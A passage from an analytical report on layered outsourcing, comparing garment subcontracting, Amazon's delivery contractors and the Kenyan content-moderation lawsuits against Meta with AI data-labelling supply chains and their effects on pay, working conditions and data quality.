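*The Rana Plaza Tragedy*, Benetton's own account, gives a more mundane explanation for the denial. Benetton had stopped working with New Wave on 3 April, three weeks before the collapse, and had removed it from the supplier register. When staff checked the register after the collapse, they found no entry for New Wave, and they took several days to reconstruct what had happened. If this is right, Benetton had the information, but nobody thought to look where it was kept. A register of current suppliers doesn't show which former suppliers made clothes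 that are already in the shops, and an AI company with a similar register would have the same trouble with a model trained on a former supplier's data.

Other buyers' links to the building varied, but some had dealt with its factories directly or had at least looked into them. NDTV (2013) reported that Primark admitted having a supplier there and that Mango admitted ordering samples. According to Canadian Underwriter, the Canadian retailer Loblaws bought clothes from Pearl Global, which subcontracted some of the work to New Wave. *Corporate Social Responsibility and the Rana Plaza Class Action* (Agarwal, Beaulne and Schiff, 2017), written by lawyers for the inspection company Bureau Veritas, notes that the company had carried out two limited social audits of a factory in the building.

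### What 32,477 orders reveal

*Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, by Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, gives much better evidence than disasters do of how often factories pass work on without permission. It uses records from an unnamed middleman in Asia that places brands' orders with factories and supervises production. The records cover all 32,477 orders that one division of the business delivered from October 2013 to May 2014, which came from 30 buyers and went to 226 factories. The factories sent 36.4% of these orders to subcontractors that were not on the middleman's list of authorised factories.

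The middleman could gather this information because its staff already checked each order during production to make sure the clothes met the specifications. If a factory had subcontracted an order, it would say where the work was so that the inspector could visit. After Rana Plaza, the division started recording whether that subcontractor was on the authorised list. It did not tell the factories about the new records or penalise them, so they had no new reason to lie. But the buyers usually heard about a subcontractor only if it was on the list.

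During the eight months, 128 of the 226 factories never diverted an order, 72 diverted some and 26 diverted every order. *Four Myths About Unauthorized Subcontracting* (2021), an article for managers by the same researchers, reports that people in the industry call the worst offenders "mock factories" because they pass the buyers' audits but make nothing themselves. The article sensibly recommends dropping these factories first, but that would leave most of the problem in place. The 26 factories received only 6.4% of all orders, and about four-fifths of the diverted orders came from the 72 factories that diverted only some of theirs.

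To find out why a factory diverts one order and not another, the researchers used this model:

USC(i, j) = α × USC(i, j−1) + β × x(i, j) + f(i) + ε(i, j)

USC(i, j) is 1 if factory *i* diverted its order *j*, and 0 otherwise. USC(i, j−1) is the same for the factory's previous order, and x(i, j) stands for features of the order such as its price and deadline. The term f(i) is the factory's usual tendency to divert work, and ε(i, j) covers everything else. α and β measure how much the previous order and the other features matter. The researchers estimated them from changes between one order and the next, which removes f(i) because it is the same for both. They also used values from earlier orders to account for the possibility that a factory's past behaviour had influenced its current prices and deadlines.

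Whether a factory had diverted its previous order to an unauthorised factory mattered most. If it had, the next order was about 31 percentage points more likely to be diverted too, an increase of 87% relative to the average rate of 36%. A price 25% below what the factory usually received for that type of garment raised the probability by 3.3 points, or 9%. Orders for well-known brands were about 8 points less likely to be diverted, a reduction of 22%, although these brands placed only 2.2% of the orders.

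Factories diverted only 24% of rush orders, compared with 38% of orders with more than two months to spare. The researchers attribute this to brands ordering plain garments well in advance, and to small informal workshops being able to sew a plain T-shirt more easily than a fashion item.

The price effect also looks small, given that low prices are the usual explanation for the problem. Bangladeshi manufacturers told Reuters that Western buyers haggled over every cent, down to the price of a shirt button, and SOMO's *Hidden subcontracting in the garment industry* likewise blames pressure for low prices and fast delivery. But the study compared each price with what the same factory had received over the previous year, so it would not detect price pressure from a buyer who always paid too little. The result is therefore evidence about unusually cheap orders, and much less about the effect of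 low prices across the industry.

The most likely reason one diverted order leads to another is that the factory is full. If it has no room for today's order, it probably won't have room for tomorrow's. The article for managers presents limited capacity as more important than price, but the research paper is more cautious. A factory might also decide to send out several similar orders together, such as the same shirt in three colours, and the data cannot show which explanation is right.

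### Could the brands have known?

The researchers next tested whether a buyer or middleman could have predicted which orders a factory would divert. They fitted simple models to the earlier orders and tried them on the later ones, varying the amount of data in each group.

| Information used in the prediction | Later orders predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None: assume that factories divert nothing | 48–62% |
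| Details of the order, such as price, deadline and size | 51–67% |
| Order details and the factory's record in the earlier months | 82–85% |
| Order details and whether the factory diverted its previous order | 92–94% |

Nearly all of the model's accuracy comes from knowing a factory's history. With only the order details that a brand could find in its own purchase orders, the model did little better than assuming that factories never divert work. Caro and colleagues also built a model for suppliers whose history is unknown. It correctly identified whether they would divert work in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 57% for guessing "never" for every factory in the full sample.

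These results weaken a brand's claim of ignorance. If an intermediary inspects every order, it is hard for the brand to argue that it had no way of finding out, rather than that it never asked. The factories were telling this intermediary's inspectors where the work was, so a brand needed a contract requiring the intermediary to record that information and pass it on more than it needed a prediction.

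The factories spoke freely when there was no penalty, but they might not stay so open. If brands started cancelling orders because of what the inspectors heard, factories would have a reason to hide their subcontractors. The researchers warn that a prediction system could have the same effect.

The 36.4% figure is also not a reliable estimate for the whole industry. The data come from one division of one middleman, which mainly served lesser-known North American brands. They cover only eight months, which is too short to account for seasonal peaks, and the researchers could not see the factories' other orders. Rates also varied widely by country. Factories in Vietnam diverted more than half of their orders, while those in Bangladesh diverted 0.15%. Scrutiny after Rana Plaza may explain the Bangladeshi figure, but the study did not test this.

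The figure also does not measure how many clothes came from dangerous workplaces, because the records do not identify the subcontractors and an unauthorised factory may be safe. The researchers heard of one quite advanced factory in China that was not on the authorised list because certification was too burdensome.

### Amazon's delivery contractors

Amazon knows which contractors deliver its parcels. In 2018 it launched a programme in which small companies, called Delivery Service Partners, employ the drivers. According to the New York City Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, Amazon sets the drivers' routes, deadlines and prices, supplies tools for monitoring them, and can end a contract unilaterally. It also leases the companies vans with its logo and provides the uniforms. *Amazon's DSP model faces scrutiny due to workers' rights concerns* (Eidelson, 2026) describes a June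 2026 Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, based on thousands of pages of confidential company records, that showed how closely Amazon regulates these drivers.

The Comptroller's office examined injury reports that the contractors filed with the federal workplace safety agency. It found reports from 36 of Amazon's contractors in New York City for 2023 and 42 for 2024. They employed the equivalent of about 3,400 full-time workers in each year. They reported 625 injuries over the two years, or 9.2 a year for every 100 full-time workers. The rate for the courier industry across New York State was 7.2 in 2023. In 89% of the contractors' cases, the injured worker had to take time off, change jobs or work with restrictions.

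These figures do not prove that contracting causes injuries. The contractors may have had more drivers and fewer office staff than other courier companies, and the two individual sites with particularly high injury rates belonged to FedEx. Amazon also does not publish the names of its contractors, so the office could calculate an injury rate only for those it had identified, even though Amazon must know all of them.

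Pay is lower at Amazon's contractors as well. Schneider, Weil and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon Drives Low Wages*, used survey data from delivery workers and found that Amazon's drivers earned an average of $19 an hour, against $35 for unionised drivers at UPS, which employs its drivers directly. About 60% of Amazon's drivers received frequent feedback on their speed from an electronic device. The wage gap combines the effects of contracting with those of a union agreement, so it can't show how much contracting alone costs a driver. FedEx also uses contractors and yet its drivers earn more than Amazon's, which suggests that contracting is only part of the reason. (Weil is one of the authors, so the brief is partly an application of his own theory of fissured workplaces.)

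Amazon's power to end contracts has had consequences similar to those at Appen and Sama. In September 2025 it dropped Cornucopia, a contractor in New York, and 150 workers who had voted to join the Teamsters union lost their jobs. Schneider and colleagues accuse Amazon of using poor performance as an excuse in several such cases.

Whether Amazon shares the duties of an employer remains in dispute. In a case about drivers at a California contractor, a judge at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles union disputes, accepted a settlement in 2026. According to FreightWaves' *Amazon scores big win at NLRB over whether it’s a joint employer*, Amazon said none of the Teamsters' claims had been found true, while the union objected that the settlement contained no finding or admission that Amazon was a joint employer. The union asked for permission to appeal, and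 the case was still open in July, according to the NLRB's docket, *Amazon.com Services, LLC and its agent Amazon Logistics, Inc*.

### How far the comparison with data work holds

Some businesses in Madagascar pass excess data tasks to informal ones, much as a garment factory subcontracts orders when it is full. Outsiders can't tell whether the clients agreed to this, because the contracts are private. The surveys, interviews and supplier lists described so far don't track individual orders, so they can't produce a figure like the 36.4% for clothing. To calculate one, researchers would need an intermediary to open its records of every batch of tasks, including the price, the deadline, the company that accepted the work and the people who eventually did it.

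In principle, such records should be easier to keep for data work than for clothing. Labelling software can log which account completed each task, when, and how long it took. A lead firm that supplies the software, as Meta reportedly did at Sama, could notice a sudden change in location or working hours without visiting the site. But several people may use one account, so the workers in Madagascar who share tasks with relatives might appear in the logs as one very productive person. Logs also help only those who can see them. Amazon's delivery system uses extensive digital tracking, but New York City still had to identify the contractors itself.

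AI data work is harder to oversee than clothing production because it often has no fixed workplace. Clothing production needs a building, machines and fabric. Simco could ask Tuba to return its fabric, and activists could search the ruins of the Tazreen factory for labels and order documents. A data worker may need only a laptop and an internet connection, which often leaves labour inspectors with no site to visit and no physical evidence to find later. Working from home also removes some of the worst dangers, such as being trapped behind locked factory exits. The remaining risks, such as low pay or distressing material, seldom produce a single event that forces companies to identify their suppliers.

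Data work can also move much faster than garment production. Orders in the clothing study allowed an average of 110 days between purchase and delivery, which gives an inspector time to find out where the garments are. An online platform can offer a task to someone in another country within minutes. By the time a regulator asks about a project in Nairobi, the client may have moved it to Manila, where the Kenyan regulator has no authority. However, a platform with plenty of registered workers can meet a sudden increase in demand by inviting more of them to join a project, so it has less need to subcontract than a factory at full capacity.

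Data workers are also less likely than garment workers to know which company they are working for. Someone sewing a label into a shirt can usually read the brand's name, though the owner of the Tazreen factory denied knowing about Walmart. A person with accounts on five platforms may work for several AI companies in one afternoon and see only project names, which makes it hard to direct a complaint to the right company.

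Data work may differ most from garment work in how clients check it. In some ways a label is easier to check than a garment, because a client can give the same photograph to three people and compare their answers. A preference comparison is harder to check, because two careful people may disagree and both have good reasons. But clients can check both without visiting the workers. The middleman in the clothing study learned about unauthorised factories because its inspectors had to examine the clothes in person. An AI company can download a batch of labels, find that they are accurate, and pay for them without learning who made them.

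The protection that famous brands enjoyed may not carry over to famous AI companies. Caro and colleagues suggest that suppliers take more care with a well-known brand's orders because they expect more press attention if something goes wrong. That requires the supplier to know whose order it is. The outsourcing firm at tier 1 normally will, but if it passes the work on under a code name, the next company down won't know the client is famous and so won't have that reason to take more care.

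## What happened when social media companies outsourced content moderation?

Content moderation, the screening of social media posts, is the closest to data work of the industries that outsourced before AI developers did, partly because the same companies do both. Sama moderated Facebook and labelled data for Meta in Nairobi, and Telus has supplied Google with data workers and Meta with moderators. In the African union's survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 18 of the 78 moderators had also labelled data.

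Content moderation is also similar to data labelling as a task. Moderators and labellers both apply a distant company's rules to material that the people who wrote the rules never saw. A video of a killing might be a boast, a news report or evidence of a war crime, and the moderator has to decide which. Platforms use many of these decisions to train software that detects banned posts, so some moderators were producing training data without being called labellers.

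### What the moderators say the job was

The most detailed description comes from the sworn statements of Nairobi moderators who sued Meta, set out in Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). Mahlet Yilma Lemma was living in Ethiopia in April 2019 when she heard that Sama wanted Amharic-speaking call centre agents. Her offer letter called her a content moderator but did not explain the term, and she says she learned what it meant during training in Nairobi.

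The trainers taught Meta's policies, and the moderators used Meta's software. Lemma says she had to watch the first and last 15 seconds of each video, decide whether it should stay up, and average no more than 60 seconds per item. Her daily target was 500 to 1,000 items. Another moderator says a non-disclosure agreement stopped her from telling her family what she had seen.

No court has tested these statements at trial. The daily target is also hard to reconcile with the time limit, since eight hours at 60 seconds an item allows only 480 items. Moderators whose interviews with AFP appeared on eNCA gave a similar handling time of 55 to 65 seconds, but a lower total of 387 to 458 items a day. Those figures are consistent with each other and amount to seven hours of continuous viewing a day.

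### A new employer for the same work

Cognizant, an American IT services company, stopped moderating content for Meta in 2020 despite substantial exit costs. In *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, Sana Ahmad (2026), a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, gives two reasons. Cognizant's moderation centre in Arizona had attracted bad publicity, and Meta controlled the work so closely, through its own software and automated management of the workers, that Cognizant saw no way to move into more valuable services. A supplier with plenty of other business can evidently stop working for Meta, which suggests that contractors are not always powerless.

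In Hyderabad, Cognizant transferred most of its moderation staff to another large contractor. According to Ahmad, workers transferred this way seldom get better conditions or prospects, because the new employer usually keeps the same surveillance and low pay. This makes sense if the client's software, targets and price determine the conditions. But Ahmad's article is an opinion piece and gives no wages or hours from before and after the transfer, so it can't show whether the Hyderabad workers ended up slightly better or worse off.

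Meta's content moderation in Nairobi passed from Sama to Majorel, another outsourcing firm, in 2023. The union's survey included people who had worked for each. In the Sama group, 85% complained of low pay and 79% feared reprisals for speaking up, compared with 73% on both counts in the Majorel group. Contracts and hours differed more. Nearly all of the shortest contracts were Sama's. Almost half of the Sama workers with contracts for six to eight hours a day said they worked more than eight, while most of the Majorel workers stayed within their contracted hours.

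The employer seems to have mattered more for job security and overtime than for pay and fear. The responses don't support a much stronger conclusion, because only about a dozen Majorel workers answered, some respondents may have worked for both firms, and Majorel also moderated TikTok.

Unlike the staff in Hyderabad, Sama's moderators did not move with the work. Majorel was recruiting while Sama was laying people off, according to Mwananchi's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs*. The moderators allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire them.

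In Barcelona, Telus cut 2,062 moderation jobs in 2025 when its contract with Meta ended, on terms agreed with the main unions. A smaller union, FIST, has since sued both companies and asked the court to cancel the redundancies, which it calls retaliation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of the workers had already started legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin. In Hyderabad, the end of a contract meant a new employer for moderators, while in Nairobi it led to a lawsuit that is still going.

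### Who sued in Kenya, and over what

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook for Sama, brought the first case in May 2022. He accused Sama and Meta of human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting, according to a history of the litigation by Nothias, a scholar at New York University.

The second case began in March 2023, after Sama announced that it would stop moderating content and make about 260 people redundant. The moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, arguing that the redundancies were unlawful and that the companies were retaliating for Motaung's case. Their group grew from 43 people in June 2023 to more than 180.

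The moderators also said Sama gave them two different explanations for their dismissal. At a staff meeting, it told them Meta had refused to renew the contract, but in the written notice it said it had decided to concentrate on computer vision, the labelling of images for AI. Sama offered 15 days' pay for each year of service, an extra month's salary and a flight home, but the moderators say that to get the money they had to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Many were foreigners whose permits depended on the job, so dismissal could also have forced them to leave the country where they were suing.

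The moderators also allege that colleagues doing the same work in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20 an hour, compared with about $2.20 in Kenya. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say that professionals looked after the moderators' mental health.

### Two years on whether Kenya could hear the case

Meta first argued that a Kenyan court had no power over an American and Irish business that neither traded in Kenya nor employed the moderators. In February 2023 Judge Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case, accepting the argument from Motaung's lawyers that Meta offered its products to Kenyans and earned advertising revenue from their use. Meta challenged the ruling, and the two sides argued for months about how to serve court papers on a company with no registered office in Kenya. In January 2024 Gakeri allowed Motaung to serve the papers in the United States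 and Ireland.

In April 2023, another ruling found that Meta could face trial over the dismissals in the group's case. The Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in September 2024, MyJoyOnline reported, and also rejected Meta's appeal in Motaung's case. Motaung had sued 28 months earlier. The appeal judges decided only that the labour court could hear the claims and did not rule on whether they were true.

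Both cases are in the Employment and Labour Relations Court, a specialist court equal in rank to the High Court, although reports often attribute these decisions to the High Court. The High Court has a separate case, in which two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse Meta of amplifying hate speech during the war in Tigray. It rejected Meta's objection to jurisdiction in April 2025, and the case was due back in court on 12 November 2026, according to Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*. The two disputes are easy to confuse. Newsday reports that the moderators want $1.6 billion in compensation, while Nothias gives 1.6 billion as the size of the fund sought for victims of hate speech.

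### The "true employer" ruling

On 2 June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya went beyond the question of jurisdiction and called Meta the moderators' true employer, partly because they used its software to review posts. Ongaya ordered Sama to halt the redundancies and keep paying the moderators, and Meta to provide medical, psychiatric and psychological care. The judge also ordered Meta and Sama to pay the costs of the application, and instructed government ministries and other public bodies, which had not appeared in court, to review the law on digital work (Mc Laughlin, 2023, *Kenyan employment court rules that Meta must provide psychological care*).

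Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) described the decision as the first of its kind in the world, as far as Foxglove knew. Foxglove is a British nonprofit that supports the moderators, but its excitement is understandable because Ongaya had given an employer's duties to the company that controlled the work, as David Weil's account of the fissured workplace recommends.

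However, these were interim orders, meant to protect the moderators until a trial. Kenya Law, which publishes the country's judgments, lists the ruling as later reviewed by another court. The finding that Meta employed the moderators was provisional, so it isn't proof that Meta was their employer.

The orders were also hard to enforce. In August 2023 the two sides agreed to mediation under a former chief justice, Willy Mutunga, and gave themselves 21 days to settle. The talks collapsed in October. DW reported that the moderators had rejected an offer as too low, and their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, said the companies kept asking for more time and then refused to accept responsibility. The moderators asked the court to hold Meta in contempt for failing to pay them, but in December Judge Mathews Nduma Nderi refused, finding no deliberate contempt.

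### Where the cases stand

The same judge was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings without setting a new date, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Naftali Wambalo, one of the moderators suing, said the delay was adding to the psychological harm from the job.

Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that in April the court refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended claim and summoned Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, for cross-examination. The moderators say her sworn statement for Meta misleadingly denied that the company took part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system could monitor them. Witnesses for Sama and for the workplace safety authorities must also answer questions. This evidence should help the judge decide how much control Meta had, which was the basis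 for the "true employer" finding.

The moderators were then waiting for a hearing date. By mid-November, four and a half years after Motaung sued, there was no reported ruling on whether anyone had trafficked, unlawfully dismissed or injured the moderators, and Ngugi described the dispute as ongoing. A proposed Kenyan law would shield companies in Meta's position from similar claims.

### How moderation became model training

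In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama to label text describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. The work resembled moderation, but whereas a Facebook moderator's decision removed a particular post, OpenAI used the labels to train a second model to recognise toxic text. That model could catch such text in a chatbot's answers or remove it from the data for future models, so one worker's judgement could affect millions of conversations.

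Billy Perrigo revealed the project in January 2023 in TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*. OpenAI had signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, at a rate of $12.50 an hour. The labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance.

Sama disputed the wages and said labellers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax. It also said the $12.50 had to cover its infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. Workers recalled reading 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the figure was 70. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could get individual counselling and refuse material without a penalty.

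These numbers are unusually useful because the client's price and the worker's wage rarely become public together. They do not show Sama's profit, since nobody outside the company knows its overheads, but they make it harder to blame the wages simply on the client paying too little. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) argues that competition keeps pay low, because a small difference in unit cost can send a contract to another country. That may be true of the industry and of Sama's other contracts, but on this one OpenAI paid at least six times what the labellers took home.

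Sama's text-labelling work for OpenAI ended eight months early. In February 2022 Sama began collecting sexual and violent images for a separate OpenAI project, including some that Sama had categorised as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the work began, and it cancelled all its work for the company. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication and that it had never wanted such images. Most of the text labellers moved to other projects and lost a monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and some lost their jobs. As with Sama's loss of the smart-glasses contract in 2026, the workers had no way to check the communications that the client and supplier disagreed about.

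Muldoon and colleagues visited three Sama centres in Kenya and Uganda a few months after Perrigo's report. They found low wages, insecure work and accounts of harassment. Sama made numerous changes after the researchers presented their preliminary results. Outside scrutiny can evidently improve conditions at a supplier, at least when researchers can gain access and the supplier relies on a reputation for ethical employment.

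### What former moderators told their union

The survey by Pidoux and colleagues gives a broader view of the work than the court papers do, though from many of the same workplaces. Researchers and the African Content Moderators Union developed it in weekly online meetings from August 2024 to March 2025. Union members described their experiences, and the group turned the recurring problems into a questionnaire. Five of the paper's eight authors are union officials who had worked for Sama or Majorel.

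This method helped because the members knew what to ask, set pay brackets that made sense locally, and could reach people who might not trust a university. Respondents stayed anonymous and could skip any question. Of the 62 who reported their real working hours, 61% said they worked more than eight hours a day, although only 44% had contracts for that long. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 86% reported high emotional stress, 83% feared reprisals for speaking up, and 75% lacked psychological support.

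But because of the same method, those percentages can't be applied to African moderators in general. The respondents were mostly Kenyan ex-moderators. They were also in touch with a union, and such people are probably more likely to have had a bad time at work. Nobody knows how many others saw the questionnaire and ignored it. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much more stress moderators suffer than, say, nearby call centre staff. The researchers call the study exploratory and do not claim that the sample is representative.

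### From moderators to data workers

A new Kenyan lawsuit makes the connection to AI directly. In August 2026, 30 former Sama workers sued Meta and Sama over work that included labelling images and audio, some of it from Meta's smart glasses. Their claims are familiar from the moderators' cases. They say they had no warning of how much sexual material they would see, and they want the court to cancel the non-disclosure agreements that they signed. An exit form bound them to silence for five years, according to Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. (The sum in the headline does not match the claim for 100 million shillings each, which would come to 3 billion for 30 people.)

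If the labour court holds that Meta employed its moderators because it controlled their software, pace and rules, lawyers for data workers could make the same argument. It would apply most easily to people who work in an outsourcing firm's office and spend every shift in one client's system. A freelancer who does twenty minutes of work for an unknown client through a platform would find it much harder to use. The Nairobi moderators could also find one another more easily because they worked together.

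The evidence of psychological harm among content moderators applies only to some data work. Labelling descriptions of child abuse for OpenAI was close to moderation, and workers who try to provoke a model into violent or sexual answers may face similar material. People who draw boxes around bicycles or grade financial forecasts don't face such material. Only three people in the union's survey had worked solely as data labellers, far too few to estimate how common distress is in that group.

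There is even less evidence about accuracy. The lawsuits and the union's survey document how the pace affected moderators, by the moderators' own account, but contain almost nothing about their decisions. A person with 60 seconds to judge half a minute of a longer video will probably get it wrong sometimes, but neither the lawsuits nor the survey measured how often.

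## Does layered outsourcing make the training data worse?

Accuracy is easier to study in data labelling than in content moderation, because researchers can give workers items whose correct labels they already know.

Layers of contractors could lower accuracy in several ways. Each company keeps part of the fee, which leaves less for the worker. Labelling guidelines can lose detail or arrive late as they pass from one company to the next, and workers' questions may never reach the client. Suppliers may push for speed. A client several contracts away also has difficulty noticing when workers lack the degrees they claimed, bought someone else's account, or are pasting in a chatbot's answers. Nearly all of these problems have been documented, but it is much harder to show that they happen because a chain has three contractors instead of one.

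### What is left of the fee

Suppose a lead firm pays $30 for an hour of data work and each of three tiers keeps 30% of what it receives. Tier 1 passes on $21, tier 2 passes on $14.70, and tier 3 pays the worker $10.29. With only one intermediary, the worker would get $21.

Real contractors can keep much more than 30%. The text labellers whom OpenAI hired through Sama took home at most 16% of the hourly rate OpenAI paid, according to TIME, or at most 30%, according to Sama. So one contractor left these workers a smaller share than three contractors do in the illustration, though not all of the money Sama kept was profit. Sacra, an outside investment research company, estimates in *Scale Must Cannibalize Its Labeling Business* that Scale AI's labelling business has a gross margin above 50%.

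Low pay makes the data worse only if people work less accurately for less money. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) tested this with 307 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform. Each person labelled the same 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for a wheelchair user. Everyone got £4.50, and a randomly chosen group could earn another £3 if at least eight of ten randomly selected answers were correct. This group labelled 80.1% of the photographs correctly, compared with 78.2% for the others.

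The experiment is only weak evidence about the effect of contractors' margins. The gain of two percentage points was small for a bonus worth two-thirds of the basic pay, but the task took about five minutes, so the experiment couldn't measure the effects of years of low wages, such as experienced people leaving or workers taking a second job. The bonus also rewarded accuracy directly, whereas a contractor that keeps less of the fee might pay a higher hourly rate instead.

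### Guidelines that lose detail

Instructions mattered far more than the bonus in the same experiment. The researchers randomly gave people one of three versions:

| What the instructions required | Photographs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Full rules: no steps, but a doorstep of up to 2 cm is acceptable; ramps must be safe and have a handrail | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules: no steps, but a small doorstep is acceptable if technically necessary; ramps must be safe | 76.8% |
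| General standard: a wheelchair user must be able to get in without another person's help | 74.9% |

Performance fell by almost nine percentage points when the rules left out little more than a measurement and a mention of a handrail. People given these incomplete rules did hardly better than people given only one general sentence. A contractor summarising a long document might drop such small details.

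The marking scheme exaggerates how badly these people understood the task. One of the researchers set the correct labels using the full rules, so a person could lose marks over a handrail requirement that nobody had mentioned. This would be a serious flaw in a test of whether people can recognise an accessible entrance, but the same mismatch could easily occur in outsourced work if a client checks labels against its complete guidelines while the workers have only a shortened version.

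The experiment didn't involve a chain of contractors, so it doesn't show how much detail real guidelines lose as they pass through one. A good contractor could also improve the guidelines, for instance by translating them or adding examples of difficult cases.

In a survey of 160 American data workers, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they did not have adequate training. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and 55% had at least one other job. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity conducted the survey for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* between April and July 2025, and interviewed 15 of the respondents. They circulated the survey on social media and through worker networks, so it probably attracted people with complaints. It also did not measure the accuracy of the respondents' work.

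Katya's second project at Mercor shows how little preparation a worker may get. The offer arrived on a Sunday, and she was to sign the contract at 5.45 that evening and join a video induction at 6.30. According to 凤凰网, she then judged how well a chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable in conversations with users, many of whom seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising English. Having just lost one project without warning, she kept working until she had to sleep. This is a poor way to get careful judgements of tone, although only Mercor was organising the work.

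### Speed targets and skipped questions

Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) observed data work at two Indian annotation centres for 160 hours in the summer of 2022. A company in Bangalore won contracts from AI developers and passed the work to six affiliated centres in smaller cities and towns, including these two. The company's headquarters was therefore between the client and the office where people labelled the data.

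Questions could still reach the client through the centres' managers, who regularly asked clients for clarification, and annotators attended briefings about new instructions. But the scoring system discouraged people from raising difficult cases. When a checker changed a label, the original annotator got an error on their record, which counted towards their performance score.

One annotator, Teju (a pseudonym), had to decide whether two products on sale were the same but could not tell whether one was a film or a video game. Her colleagues were not sure either, and one advised her to skip the task because a lower accuracy rate would mean a meeting and a lecture. Skipping protects the annotator's accuracy rate but leaves the developer without a label for a hard example. The client may also never learn that its guidelines don't cover films that have been made into games.

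Hard examples are useful partly because people disagree about them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 165 American crowd workers disagreed more when labelling texts that had also divided other human annotators or a group of language models. Their disagreement therefore gave some information about which texts were ambiguous. A system that counts every answer as right or wrong discards this information.

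The clients also influenced the pace. Before a new kind of task began, a team would try it for an hour or so to work out a reasonable target. In one mapping project the team arrived at 50 tasks an hour, but the client wanted 60 or 70. Going from 50 to 70 would cut the time for each task from 72 seconds to 51. A senior manager at headquarters objected that nobody could keep up the speed of the first hour day after day. But the managers also hoped to get more work from the same clients, which made it awkward to refuse.

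A developer could set its own employees an equally unrealistic target, but an outsourcing firm competing for the next contract has an additional reason to accept one.

In the American survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. The wheelchair experiment gives this some support, since people who could earn the bonus spent 27% longer on each photograph and were slightly more accurate. But they had no time limit, so the experiment can't show how many errors a tight one would cause.

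### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

The best-known account of bad data from a contractor concerns "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme for training Google's AI. It was supposed to use experts in the relevant subjects. Sam Blum investigated it for Inc. magazine in 2025, shortly after Meta bought into Scale, using internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024. Landymore summarises the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

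The documents described independent contractors on Scale's platforms Remotasks and Outlier flooding the programme with spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid because there were too many to catch. Some spammers whom Scale removed used a VPN, which hides a user's location, to come back.

A former manager who approved contributors' work for Remotasks said that clients asked for people with particular degrees, but nobody checked whether the contributors had them. The manager also recalled that the department that assigned workers put 800 spammers on the team at once, and they spammed every task. Scale's countermeasures were crude. Memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which would also have excluded honest workers.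 Supervisors were also advised to run answers through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text from ChatGPT.

Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies. It told Inc. that the documents showed it had clear safeguards to find and remove spam before anything reached a customer.

Both accounts could be largely true. Scale might have paid for a great deal of spam and then deleted most of it. The published details show that spam entered Scale's system, but not how much of it reached Google. Google could have measured this by checking the data it received, but no figure from Google is public, so outsiders can't tell whether the spam made Gemini any worse.

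The chain was also short, since Google hired Scale and Scale recruited the workers through its own platforms. As the tier 1 contractor, Scale was responsible for checking degrees and removing spammers, and there was no lower contractor to prevent it from doing so. The case is good evidence that fast hiring with weak checks produces bad work, but poor evidence about the effect of adding tiers.

### Accounts for sale

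Crowdwork platforms often pay according to where a worker lives, so an account registered in a rich country is valuable to someone in a poor one. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, the journalists Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers went undercover to see how people trade these accounts.

The journalists first posed as "Bartolome", a man with a Spanish phone number, and joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan number, "Felix", started opening an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. He used a residential proxy, which makes a connection appear to come from a home and is harder to detect than a VPN. Felix said he obtained ten false accounts a day this way. The journalists stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID.

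They also tried to buy an account but never received one. The seller asked for $70, then another $30, and after getting both payments demanded $50 more.

In another test, the journalists posed as "Tudor", a Romanian who offered 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work. An Indian man offered to sell them access to his own account for $25. They also spoke to six Kenyans, one of whom said he already worked on a Canadian's account and kept half the money. Another said he managed a team of workers but that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier would not say whether it could be certain who was doing its tasks. It said that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts.

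Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports that a search found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the journalists contacted it. The main AI training companies ban the trade, and internal documents showed that Scale had been fighting fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years.

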